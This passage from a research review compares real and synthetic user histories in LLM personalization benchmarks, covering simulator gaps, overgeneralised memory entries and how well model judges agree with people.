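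In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sorted conversations into 500 groups by how the user behaved, then measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups. On this measure, where 0 means no difference, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding tasks and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. They matched real users better in what they asked for and what background they gave than in how they expressed themselves. That makes tests of irony and tone, such as RealPref's stylistic cues, more doubtful than tests of plain content.

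Neither study counted preference cues, but the donated ChatGPT histories give a rough idea of how common they are. ChatGPT saved about six notes per user that went beyond what the user had said, drawn from at least 100 conversations per person. PersonaMem-v2 includes about twenty preferences per user in a history of 32,000 tokens. ChatGPT may have missed many cues, so real histories could contain more than its notes reflect.

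Real users may also be less consistent than synthetic ones. *EXACT* (2026) looked for the styles that best fitted individual people's ratings of summaries. For one person, the best match was concise, humorous and full of internet slang on some topics, and concise, exclamatory and formal on others. These are only a few case studies, and with so few ratings per person, some of the switching may be noise. But if it is common, CUPID, where preferences depend on context, is more realistic than PrefEval, where they hold everywhere.

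### What real histories add

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compares real users' conversations from WildChat with synthetic histories from PrefEval, CUPID and a third dataset. For both, Llama 3.3 70B listed lasting facts and preferences for each user, and three annotators judged whether the conversations supported them. The share of doubtful or wrong entries was 22 percentage points higher for real users.

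Over half of the entries that annotators were unsure about were overgeneralisations, such as "is learning French" inferred from one translation request. Another 16% presented the content of a task as a fact about the user, such as "five years of marketing experience" taken from a made-up cover letter.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why real histories could produce more false entries even if their cues were just as clear. Suppose a model notices 80% of real cues and also sees a cue in 5% of sessions that have none. If half the sessions contain a cue, as they might in a synthetic history, the share of its entries that are right is

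$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 94\%$$

If only one session in twenty contains a cue, the share falls to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 46\%$$

The model is equally good in both cases. It just has many more chances to be wrong when most conversations reveal nothing lasting.

WildChat identifies users only by internet address, so one "user" in the comparison may be several people sharing a connection. The comparison also can't measure missed cues, because nobody knows what these users really preferred. It is therefore still unclear whether real cues are harder to notice than planted ones.

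*Bespoke* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) relies on users to say what they wanted instead of guessing. Thirty people searched the web and chatted with Google's Gemini for three weeks as part of their daily lives, producing 2,870 sessions. Each then wrote five short requests, explained in full what they wanted from each, scored the answers themselves and said what was wrong with them. The researchers tested six search assistants from 2024 and 2025 and found that many fell short, and that results depended strongly on how the assistant condensed the history. The synthetic tests of memory systems found similar results.

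There is also direct evidence that real histories contain usable cues. In *APeB*, which uses logs of shoppers' behaviour, refining a vague product search with the shopper's history consistently improved the results.

### When models write, answer and judge

In several tests, the same model or a close relative fills more than one role, as GPT-5 did in PersonaMem-v2 and GLM-4.6 in the test with the dinner for guests. CUPID's check with other writers found little favouritism, but swapping one model for another can only detect an advantage for one of them, not any habit that all models might share and people don't.

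Zhang and colleagues asked three people and five models from different developers which facts about a user should affect the answer to a request. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), averaged 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people, and 0.30 between a model and a person. People considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while models chose 40–60%. Two model judges may therefore agree because they make the same mistake.

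The same models then wrote personalised answers using only the facts that people had marked as relevant. People rated 54.6% of these answers as no better than a generic one. They were rating on behalf of strangers, and the requests came from another dataset, so the exact figure means little. But in the earlier study, 87 people compared answers to their own questions and showed no overall preference for personalised answers either.

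All the model judges gave higher ratings than people did. Several also scored an answer higher if it mentioned the user's traits, as in "given your interest in machine learning", though this made almost no difference to people's ratings. Models that wrote such phrases more often tended to reward them more when judging. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only five models, but it is a reason to be cautious about RealPref's awareness score, which requires a mention of the preference.

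How well a judge performs depends on what it knows and what it has to decide. In *Bespoke*, a GPT-5 judge's scores correlated at 0.46 with the user's own scores when it knew nothing about the user, and at 0.85 when it had the user's explanation of the request and their comments on other answers. Judges in synthetic tests usually know the true preference, so they are closer to the second case. *iPrefBench* (2026) breaks success into narrow criteria, and its judge agreed with people on 95.7% of them.

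Broad verdicts from model judges are less reliable. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four model judges predicted what real users would like in personalised research reports no better than if they had always given the most common answer. *PersEvalBench* (2026) found that judges often noticed a problem with under-personalised answers but got its direction wrong, even when they had the user's full history.

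### Which results hold up

The makers of synthetic tests can fairly answer some of these criticisms by pointing out that only invented users give them known answers and controlled comparisons. With real conversations, Zhang and colleagues' annotators agreed only weakly (0.31) on which statements about a user the text supported. Privacy also makes real histories harder to use. The *Bespoke* researchers set up separate Google accounts and removed sensitive information from the histories, which probably took out some important preferences, such as those about health. Naous and colleagues suggest using simulation to find flaws that affect many people, and real users to learn how particular groups differ.

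This reply works best for comparisons within one test. PrefEval's reminder raised models' scores on the same conversations, so unrealistic dialogue can't explain the change. It is also fairly safe to conclude that implicit cues are generally harder than explicit ones, because several teams found this with different ways of writing the cues. It isn't safe to conclude how much harder they are, because that depends on how the model that wrote the cues hid them.

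The evidence that assistants tend to apply too many preferences is stronger. RPEval and BenchPreS found this with invented users, and Zhang and colleagues also found it using human judgements and facts from real conversations.

Absolute scores on synthetic histories don't carry over to real users. A model that scores 45% on PersonaMem-v2 could do better with real users, because many of their requests need no personal knowledge, or worse, because their histories contain fewer cues and more misleading ones. Small differences between models are also unreliable, since Seshadri and colleagues found that changing the simulator alone can shift success rates by up to nine points. A system trained on synthetic histories also needs testing on real ones before anyone can say it has learned to understand users.

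Zhou and colleagues propose a way to check simulator results without repeating every task with people. Researchers would compare assistants on the full set of tasks using simulators, have people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the assistants rank the same in both. To test preferences, those people would have to be the users whose histories the assistant has read. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) partly does this. It checks a model judge against ratings by the people who took part in the conversations, then uses that judge to score new assistants' replies at the same points in those conversations.
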